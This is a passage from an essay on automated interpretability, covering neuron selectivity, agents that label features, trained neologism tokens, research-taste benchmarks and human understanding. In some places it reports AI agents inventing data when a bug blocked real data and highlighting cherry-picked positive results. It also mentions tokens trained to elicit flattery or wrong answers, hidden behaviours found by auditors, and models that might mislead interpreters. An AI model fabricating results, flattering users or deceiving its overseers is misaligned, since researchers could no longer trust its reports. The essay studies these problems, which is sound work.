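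The neurons may also be less selective than they appear. In two mixture-of-experts models, they responded to a narrow range of tokens partly because the router had sent them a narrow range. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

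### A neuron that writes "John"

The third piece of work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It considered three standard objections: that a neuron activates on unrelated inputs, that layers represent the same concept in different ways, and that a model spreads each fact over many neurons.

They studied what a neuron adds to the model's internal state as well as what activates it. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret each neuron's fixed output, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons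 generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if one considers only its inputs. Choi and colleagues based their automated description of the neuron on its activations, and the description does not mention the name.

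This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that a unit's inputs and outputs can differ. It also limits what the 1% means, since Shone and Dunlap did not find that neurons activate on only one kind of input. The "John" neuron responds to two subjects but has one output, so whether it has one job or two depends on whether jobs are counted by input or by output. Their result and the 90% estimate both favour studying neurons, but neither confirms the other because they measure different things.

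*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. These results are respectable given that using neurons requires no second model, and they do not depend on how anyone defines a neuron having one job.

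### The sceptics

The essay was very popular at first. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman praised it and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Other researchers objected, including Christopher Potts of Stanford University. According to *Media Monitor*, he told MIT Technology Review that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. He was speaking in October, before Goodfire and others published their technical studies in November. The claim that people and machines can describe strong activations is now considerably more than a hunch, but there is much less evidence that recursive generalization explains the remaining mixtures.

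Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of the best models' internal processes that anyone understands at under 0.01%. This figure and the 90% figure can both be right, because researchers could know the main function of nearly every neuron while knowing little about how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The sparsity results for larger models strengthen Hilton's objection.

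*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a later summary of the same reporting, says Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. In the first article, Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

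*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a further limit: nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' models, whose designs are secret. Even so, testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to carry over.

### Who did which part?

People supplied the concepts in this dispute. "Recursive generalization" is Cammarata's term, and he traces the idea to a little-noticed subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on, two years before researchers first used GPT-4 to explain neurons. Since then, it has become easier to watch neurons develop during training. Cammarata also proposed the V-shape reading and reinterpreted the dog circuit, which he had helped discover.

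Agents came into the dispute later. In Tigges and colleagues' study, they experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which other models used to make predictions. The claim that most neurons are easy to describe had until then rested largely on Cammarata's judgement. The descriptions allowed it to be tested with predictions that could fail, so readers who distrust that judgement can check how well the predictions did. Shone and Dunlap gave a Claude agent a smaller role, which was to choose neurons for the practical tasks based on their activating passages, descriptions and outputs. In some cases they used a simple similarity search instead.

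Cammarata describes a similar division of labour when he recommends "rapid normal science" on networks, in which agents run experiments at scale to test explanations. "Normal science" is the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for research within a framework that scientists already accept.

People contributed even to the routine work, as the Titanic neuron shows. An automated tool in the Qwen3-32B audit reported that the neuron had several unrelated jobs. When Cammarata and his colleagues looked more closely, they saw that in many of the seemingly unrelated cases the next word was "boat". The tool had correctly applied its rule for counting unrelated cases, but people had to notice that the rule was wrong because it used only the text before each activation.

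Such corrections can also bias the result. If people recheck only the neurons a tool labels messy, the share that looks clean can only go up. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the neurons labeled clean, and look just as hard for second functions the tool missed. Agents are well suited to that check, since it mostly requires patience and many test sentences.

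## Can agents form new concepts and choose what to explore?

In the dispute over neurons, agents contributed tests and descriptions, but they might be capable of more. The table therefore goes through the checklist for exploratory work one task at a time. It leaves out the choice of what to explore, which raises separate problems.

| Task | What agents do | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vary conditions | Write test sentences, edit images, try every token in a template | The tools, which limit what an agent can vary |
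| Separate indispensable from modifying conditions | Write near misses, remove components singly and together | The score, which seldom rewards dropping a needless condition |
| Find rules | State when one unit activates or what it promotes | Rules about units in general |
| Revise concepts | Reword, narrow or split a label | New terms, and the standard for what counts as one concept |
| Check significance | Steer or suppress a unit and observe the output | The practical task the unit should matter for |
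| Fix reference | Test whether removing a unit has the predicted effect | The kind of unit: neuron, feature or attention head |

Agents are best at varying conditions, as DAFI's scans of a whole vocabulary show. But MAIA, SAGE, InterpAgent and DAFI all experiment on a network that has already been trained. Cammarata also trained new networks, and test sentences alone could not have supported "recursive generalization", which is a claim about how neurons develop. This limit comes from the tools the agents are given, since agents that write their own code can also train networks.

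Agents are less consistent at separating conditions. HyVE did it well when it tested whether an attention head was a backup for two others. InterpAgent never found out whether its French feature responded only to text about technology. If all the French passages in a sample are about technology, "informal French" and "informal French about technology" get the same detection score, so an agent gains nothing by testing the shorter label.

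People have mostly decided what an agent will describe before it starts. An agent that receives feature 9004 can report that the feature is polysemantic, but its task is still to describe that feature, even if a combination of several features would be a better object of study. Automating the choice is also risky, because a search like OpenAI's in GPT-2 favours directions that are easy to describe.

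### Old words and new concepts

According to one argument, agents cannot form new concepts at all. The explainer has to write a short description that another language model can apply. Both models learned their words from human text, so a description scores well only if it uses words the scoring model has already learned. The explainer can therefore only recombine existing words.

The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people also make concepts out of existing words. "Convexity detector", "lines of force" and "recursive generalization" consist of familiar words. They were new because they grouped phenomena in a way nobody had before, and because researchers could use them to state further rules. There are also plenty of combinations, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word strings, though most are nonsense.

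The main difficulty is that a new term shortens descriptions only if it is reused. Suppose a concept takes 60 words to define and one word to name. Describing 100 units takes 6,000 words if the definition is repeated for each unit, but 160 if it is given once and each unit is then described by name. For a single unit, adding the name makes the description longer, at 61 words instead of 60. An agent that labels every unit from scratch is always describing a single unit, so it gains nothing by coining a term. DAFI does carry successful repairs from one feature to the next, but these are procedures, not terms. A glossary that agents could add to and scoring models could read would give agents a reason to coin terms. The 101 features that all carry the label "plural nouns" would be a good place to try one.

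Natural language autoencoders are trained under a different incentive, which rewards good reconstructions. In some early runs, their text drifted away from readable English, though it may have become an arbitrary code with no concepts in it.

### Teaching a model a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that we need new words because people and machines divide the world up differently. These neologisms would name machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

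Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add that a new word guards against confirmation bias. OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The three researchers would give the machine's version of sentiment a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede that existing words can express any new idea if the description is long enough. They argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use, as it would be if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. This supports a weaker claim than their title, namely that sustained work requires new words in practice, which is also the point of the calculation about reuse. It leaves open whether any machine concept is beyond description in English.

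They also devised a way to give a model a new word. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its layers do anything else. The researchers add a token to the vocabulary and put it in prompts, such as a question followed by a request for "a *w* answer", where *w* is the new token. Each prompt comes with a response y⁺ that fits the intended concept and a response y⁻ that does not. Training then looks for the embedding e that minimises

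average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over all prompts x

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

In the researchers' first small experiments, one token stood for variety. Without it, a Gemma model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always chose 5 or 7, and 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the token to the prompt made the guesses much more varied. Another token stood for response quality, which the researchers defined by Gemma's scores for its own answers. When prompts used this token, Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for requests for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for requests for "extremely not good" ones, although training had never included a negation.

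Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B. They trained tokens for seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples for each, and measured how far each token moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (result − ordinary) / (training examples − ordinary)

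They also asked the model what each new word meant. They put twelve open-ended questions to it, had a Gemini model condense the answers into a description, and replaced the token with that description in the prompt. They call this last step plug-in evaluation. These are five of the seven concepts:

| Concept | Ordinary | Training examples | Gap closed by token | Gap closed by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
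| One-sentence answer | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 | 98% | 98% |
| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 | 36% | 39% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% |

Across all seven, the tokens closed 92% of the gap on average and the descriptions 83%. That is impressive, because the model never saw a definition of any token in training. But plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the same effect as the token, not whether it means the same thing. The description of the "wrong answer" token included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would produce wrong answers whatever the token means.

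Single-word synonyms did worse, but one had an odd effect. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of an early version of the one-sentence token, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word whose effect on models people would not expect from its meaning.

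A further experiment came closer to a machine's own concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a token for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than its usual answer, a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the token, and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. For brevity, which does have an everyday name, examples worked better than a token, 92% against 74%.

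These tokens meet some of Steinle's requirements for a concept, because they have stable effects, apply to new questions, and combine with other words. In Haueis's terms, the training examples give each token an operational definition. But Ampère and Faraday formed their concepts because the old ones had failed in experiments, whereas here people picked a contrast first and then trained a token to match it. Nobody used the tokens to state a rule, and the model could not have done so, because Hewitt and colleagues allowed the tokens in its input but not its output.

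So a trained token is better understood as a name for a concept than as evidence that a machine has formed one. It could still be part of how an agent forms a concept. The agent might find two groups of features that share a label but behave differently, train a token on the contrast between them, and use it to describe further features. The token would function as a concept if it helped a scoring model predict those features better than the original examples did.

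### Better experiments, but not yet better questions

Evidence about choosing experiments is much more favourable to machines. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark, *TasteVal*, supplies the problems and tests the other two abilities on eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time.

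The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. They measured taste by how efficiently a model used computation, so a model that reaches the expert's score with half the computation has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

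Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. Final scores have not sped up in the same way and still double about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, because a slightly better model then reaches any given score much sooner. The speed at which models match experts' results is therefore improving faster than their ability to exceed those results.

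Every TasteVal task comes with a score to raise. An agent that explores a network without a settled question has no such score, and research on choosing questions is less encouraging:

- In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.
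- Anthropic asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

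The last two benchmarks measure agreement with people. A model with unusual but excellent judgement would do badly on both, because it would prefer proposals that most researchers rejected or had not thought of. The benchmarks therefore show that models do not yet choose as researchers do, but not that models choose badly. Hall and Myers's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they asked whether the models' questions were better than the published ones.

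### Predicting research and recommending it

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi examines the difference between what researchers will do and what they ought to do. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* distinguishes execution, where a machine pursues a goal people have set, from agenda-setting, where it influences the goal. The property that matters for an agenda is pursuitworthiness, which is whether a question deserves further work, whatever the answer.

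Many agenda-setting systems learn from published papers to predict which ideas researchers will connect next. A system might correctly predict a link between two ideas because well-connected, well-funded institutes work on them. That makes the research likely, but it isn't a reason to think the research worthwhile or to recommend it. Because these systems learn from published papers, they also miss unfunded projects and unpublished results.

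If researchers follow a system's recommendations, they also make its predictions come true, whether or not the recommendations were good. Khosrowi points out that the system could speed up research people would have done anyway, open up good questions they would have missed, or spare them bad ones. It could also steer them towards poor questions and crowd out good ones. Measuring the system's accuracy doesn't show which of these happened, because nobody sees what the researchers would have done without it.

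Labels could have a similar effect. Researchers who browse a database of features will tend to study the ones with clear labels, and their papers will make the network look as if it consists of such features. But interpretability experiments, unlike those in most sciences, are cheap enough to repeat under different research agendas. Researchers could let agents choose half of the units to study, draw the other half at random, and compare what they learn from each.

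There is also evidence for letting machines propose questions. Khosrowi describes a trial at Imperial College London of Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several language-model agents. Biologists asked it how certain genes move between bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their result, and some of its other hypotheses led to new lines of research in their laboratories. In another project, research leaders rated how interesting they found 4,400 machine-generated ideas, and gave nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5. However, people still chose the question in the first project and judged the ideas in the second.

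Khosrowi doubts that people can always set the goals and leave machines to work out how to reach them, because researchers often discover their goals during the research. Goodfire's new way of counting a neuron's functions is an example, because an agent told to use the old way would have had no reason to propose it.

### When a surprising result is worth following

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how the company's researchers used agents built on 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, they gave an agent called Scribe a model of DNA sequences, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. Scribe found a feature that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers had already found and published this feature.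 In another test, Scribe found a direction in the weights of an image model that researchers could remove to reduce unwanted memorisation.

Goodfire finds agents most useful where a task benefits from broad knowledge or from trying many approaches. For example, an agent recognises the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a gene's protein-coding stretch, which a machine-learning specialist might miss. Several agents can also try different approaches to the same question at once, and Goodfire treats agreement between them as replication. This is a reasonable way to catch coding errors, but agents built on the same model may agree because they share assumptions.

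The agents' main weakness was judging results. Software can be checked with tests, but an agent has no comparable way to check that an experiment is finished or correct. Scribe and similar agents tended to be too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug blocked the real data, or highlighted the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Others accepted perfect accuracy as a breakthrough when it came from an error in the code. Goodfire had some success with a second model that criticised the work, and expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved. It also noted that agents lacked a lasting memory of a project. Such a memory matters for forming concepts, because Ampère took weeks to form his and drew on failed experiments.

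A good explorer has to tell a surprising result that deserves attention from one that does not. The physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion want to put such abilities into a form that machines can compute. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, argue that autonomous science needs workable definitions of curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity, novelty and understanding that do not depend on human psychology. They discuss two existing measures of surprise. Surprisal measures how improbable a result was:

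surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Bayesian surprise measures how far the result changes the agent's beliefs about its hypotheses h:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | result) × log₂ [P(h | result) / P(h)]

To see how they differ, suppose an agent gives equal odds to two explanations of the French feature, "informal French" and "informal French about technology". It tries a French sentence about cooking, which it expects to activate the feature with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. If the feature activates, the surprisal is 1 bit and the Bayesian surprise is about 0.53 bits. The result is useful because the agent now gives the first explanation a probability of 0.9.

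Now suppose an English sentence about cooking activates the feature, though both explanations gave that only a 1% chance. The surprisal is 6.6 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the result favors neither explanation. An agent that looks for Bayesian surprise would ignore it. The result might be noise or a bug, but if it keeps happening, both explanations are wrong and the agent needs one that is not on its list. Ørsted faced a similar result when his needle moved in a way that fitted neither attraction nor repulsion. A repeatable result with high surprisal and no Bayesian surprise would be a good signal for an agent to stop choosing between its hypotheses and look for new concepts.

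Curiosity also has a simple computable version. Krenn and Champion describe game-playing agents that earn a reward for actions whose consequences they cannot predict. These agents learn to play many games without using the score. An interpretability agent could seek out the units it predicts worst in the same way. Some of those will be noisy or too mixed to predict, and the agent could waste all its effort on them unless it also checked whether its predictions were improving.

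Judging which ideas are interesting has proved more difficult. Krenn helped run the survey of 4,400 machine-generated ideas, yet Krenn and Champion admit that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. They also warn that automated scientists may leave whole areas unexplored because of hidden biases in how people built them. InterpAgent's instruction to abandon features that fit none of the topics under study is a bias of this kind, though a visible one. Krenn and Champion expect people to set the broad directions and allocate resources even if artificial scientists succeed.

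### Can a machine make a discovery?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can discover anything. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that it can. Their opponents, whom they call Cognitivists, hold that discoverers need certain mental capacities. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, for example, requires competence in the field and insight into the limits of that competence. These requirements explain why the farmers who dug up pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 did not make a scientific discovery, whereas the palaeontologists who spent years looking for a fossil between fish and land animals did.

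Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered pulsars in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed a recurring irregularity in the output of a radio telescope and kept investigating, although she could not yet explain what it meant. They argue that if she made a discovery, the capacities Cognitivists demand cannot be essential. In their view, a discoverer must reveal a gap in knowledge or bridge one. The farmers did neither, since they found the pieces by accident and archaeologists identified them.

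Duede and Friedman's real example of a machine discovery concerns packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A language model wrote candidate rules as computer code, a program scored them, and the model tried to improve the best ones, over about a million rounds. The resulting new rule packs bins tightly but avoids leaving small, useless gaps, and it beat the standard methods. Duede and Friedman credit the system because its designers could not have found the rule alone.

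This is the best case for the machines. They reach results that people had looked for and missed, and it seems arbitrary to deny that these are discoveries because of how the machines reached them. The case is stronger now that AI is quickly solving hard open problems in mathematics, as Hall and Myers note. But all these successes bridge gaps that people had already identified. So does Duede and Friedman's other machine example, an imagined future system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Exploratory work more often has to reveal a gap, and Duede and Friedman give no example of a machine doing that.

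Cognitivists can use this to argue, on more practical grounds, that an agent without competence and self-criticism will find it hard to tell a gap in knowledge from a bug, even if they are not part of the definition of discovery. Bell Burnell may have lacked a theory of pulsars, but she knew her instrument's output well enough to see that something was unusual, and she neither dismissed it nor announced a breakthrough. Goodfire's agents often failed at this. Duede and Friedman themselves accept that competence and self-criticism help scientists decide which claims deserve attention, and that automated science will need something to replace them.

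Interpretability already has a borderline case in head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which was labelled a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues' agent produced evidence against this published label, but people had to notice that the label, which was used to grade the agent, might be wrong.

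## Do people still understand networks that machines have explored?

Haklay and colleagues could doubt the label on head 2.6 because they knew what a previous-token head does, could run the model themselves, and had enough experience with attention heads to suspect that either the answer key or the agent might be wrong. As agents take over more of the experiments, individual researchers could lose their understanding of how a network works and the skill that comes from doing experiments. The field could also lose its ability to use and check what the agents report, even if every finding is recorded.

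These losses can occur separately. A team might use a database of labels to repair its models reliably even though nobody on the team could explain how the models work. It might even keep doing so for some years after its last experienced experimenter left.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Carl Hempel, who did foundational work on scientific explanation, regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science that was irrelevant to philosophy. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagree. In their account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues adopt this account in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) because it lets them judge understanding by what scientists can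 do with an idea.

For example, someone who understands the Dallas circuit can tell, without running the model, that replacing the Texas features with the California ones should change "Austin" to "Sacramento". Someone without that understanding could get the same answer by running the model, but that would be calculation rather than understanding in this sense.

Intelligibility also depends on who is using the theory. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), de Regt argues from cases in the history of physics that scientists value different qualities in a theory, and that their skills determine which qualities make it intelligible to them. Faraday could reason with lines of force decades before most physicists could. De Regt writes in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that theories are intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully. If he is right,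 a field that loses its experimental skill loses some of its understanding, even if its papers and databases survive.

Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Likewise, a program might discover the best material yet for storing energy, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could apply the principle behind it in other cases without a computer.

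Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways computers could contribute to understanding. They could work like a microscope, supplying data that people could not get otherwise. They could inspire people by producing surprises that people then make sense of. Or they could be agents of understanding themselves, able to generalise from observations and apply a concept to new phenomena. As of 2022, Krenn and colleagues had found no example of the third in science.

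In one of their examples of inspiration, a computer search found that ammonia under high pressure can form an unexpected stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid–base chemistry. This ionisation became a general principle that chemists can apply to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

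Most feature labels have contributed little to understanding, because a label for one feature has few consequences for the rest of the network. "Recursive generalization" would contribute more if it is correct, because someone who understands it can make a reasonable guess about what a half-trained neuron will later detect.

According to *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), Krenn and colleagues say an agent of understanding must also be able to transfer its understanding to a human expert. It is unclear whether a machine must understand something before it can help people understand it, but the machine does have to communicate it to them.

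### A million labels

Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". An illusion of understanding is a mistake about how much one understands. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people reported understanding a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it well, though they had learned nothing about how it works. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge, and so did students who answered test questions with AI assistance.

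Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions of understanding that AI could encourage in science. A researcher with a database of a million machine-written labels, each with a detection score, could have all three.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. A researcher who reads the label "activates on full stops" beside a score of 97% may think the feature is explained, even though the score concerns only when the feature activates, not what it does to the output. Messeri and Crockett point out that people prefer explanations that are simple, broad, reductive and quantitative, and that such explanations make people feel they understand, whether or not they understand much. A five-word label with a percentage has most of these qualities. Human experts' more careful descriptions have fewer of them, and also got lower scores.

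Researchers under the illusion of exploratory breadth believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They give an example from social science, where self-report measures became more common than behavioural ones as online studies became popular, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Similarly, tests of what activates a feature are easy to run on a million features, while steering takes more work.

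A database with a million entries can also look complete when it isn't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and correspond to directions. If a network represents something in another way, the database will have no entry for it and no sign that one is missing.

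The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent every standpoint. Human opinion influences the labels in the database, though it may not seem to because one model wrote them and another scored them. Both models learned from human text, and people chose the prompts, the test passages and the standard for what counts as one concept. If the two models share a blind spot, the first will write a wrong label and the second will score it highly.

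Messeri and Crockett's article is a forecast, and the experiments it cites on these illusions concern other tools. Interpretability researchers have also been unusually quick to criticise their own scores, which suggests that they aren't easily fooled. But the specialists who found the faults ran their own tests. The illusions are a greater danger for people who will use the database without ever having tested a feature. Messeri and Crockett add that better AI will not solve the problem and may make it worse, because people put more trust in more convincing tools. Better AI could plausibly strengthen the feeling of understanding, but someone who trusts a database too much will still make fewer mistakes if its labels are accurate.

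### Instruments and colleagues

No scientist checks everything personally. A biologist relies on a microscope that somebody else built and on measurements from laboratories in other countries. Messeri and Crockett accept this and describe science as a community of knowledge, in which each member benefits from what the others know. So it might seem unfair to expect any one person to understand a network with millions of features.

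Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, compare AI to computer simulations. Two decades ago, some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied heavily on simulations, because they thought real understanding required solving the equations on paper. Astronomers now accept simulations as a legitimate part of their knowledge, though they still check them against observations. Ting and colleagues suggest that AI could follow the same course. They use the idea of pragmatic understanding, which people have if they can reliably use their knowledge, tools and standards to achieve scientific aims. Such understanding comes in degrees and depends on the purpose.

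Networks are much easier to check than galaxies. A sceptical reader can type a new sentence into an open model and see whether the feature activates. Experts can test a random sample of 400 labels instead of all million and still estimate the share of faulty ones to within about five percentage points, however large the database is. Users then know how far to trust a label they look up, though not which labels outside the sample are faulty.

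The comparison with instruments is weaker in other ways. Scientists calibrate an instrument on objects they have already measured, but hardly any real features have an agreed explanation against which to calibrate an agent. An agent's report also already contains an interpretation, whereas people interpret an instrument's reading themselves. Ting and colleagues similarly say that people have to interpret AI systems' responses and cannot simply read them off.

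Agents resemble colleagues more than instruments, but colleagues who check each other's work usually have different training and habits, which makes them less likely to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of the errors, one error in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they are copies of the same model with the same blind spots. A million labels from one model have therefore had less independent checking than a community of researchers would provide.

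Sampling also requires people who know how to test a feature, and most of them learned by doing it. The economist Herbert Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which have clear goals and methods, from ill-structured ones, which somebody has to formulate first. Ting and colleagues warn that if scientists give the well-structured work to AI and keep the job of finding problems, they might lose the expertise they need to find them.

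Ting and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't measure it. New tools create skills as well as destroy them, and an astronomer who never solves an equation by hand may be very good at noticing when a simulation has gone wrong. The Titanic neuron gives some reason for concern in interpretability, though, because Cammarata and his colleagues caught the automated tool's mistake by going through individual cases, which someone who had only read its reports would have had no reason to do. An easy precaution would be to have newcomers explain some units by hand before they see the machine's labels.

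### A model that explains itself

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, in which a language model teaches people about itself through conversation. Despite the similar name, this differs from using automated interpretability agents, which study some other network and may produce reports that nobody reads. The goal of agentic interpretability is for a person to learn about the model they are talking with.

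A method counts as agentic interpretability if the model takes the initiative (for example, by offering a clarification nobody asked for), the conversation runs over many turns, and the model and the user each build an understanding of the other. The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, which helps the user understand the model better. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. Unlike a database, which gives everyone the same label, a good teacher would find out what a particular student is ready for.

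In one hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failed experiments, points developers to patterns they have overlooked. In another, researchers change a model's activations while they talk with it, and ask it to explain what changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. The method could also help with a deceptive model, because the model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see inside it.

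Kim and colleagues admit that the approach gives up some completeness for interactivity. A conversation covers only what the participants discuss and may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to mislead them. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend what they call inspective methods, which examine the model's internals without relying on its cooperation. Conversations also leave nothing for other people to examine, so they suggest ending each one with a written summary, which would help the field as well as the individual student.

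A more basic difficulty is that models often can't explain their own behavior correctly. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who produce fluent sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person and a model can work out the reasons together. But a model that teaches fluently, adapts to its student and is wrong about its own workings would easily give the student an illusion of explanatory depth. The student's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the method works, and Kim and colleagues rightly propose to measure what the student can do afterwards.

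### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn concepts from a machine. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program's network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

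They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. For a given position, let z⁺ be the activations along the continuation it preferred and z⁻ those along a worse one. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

so that the concept is present at least as strongly throughout the preferred plan as in the alternative. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because concepts that separate the two are likely to be advanced.

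Next they filtered the candidates for concepts that were teachable and new to people. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they compared how well they could reconstruct v from activations in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

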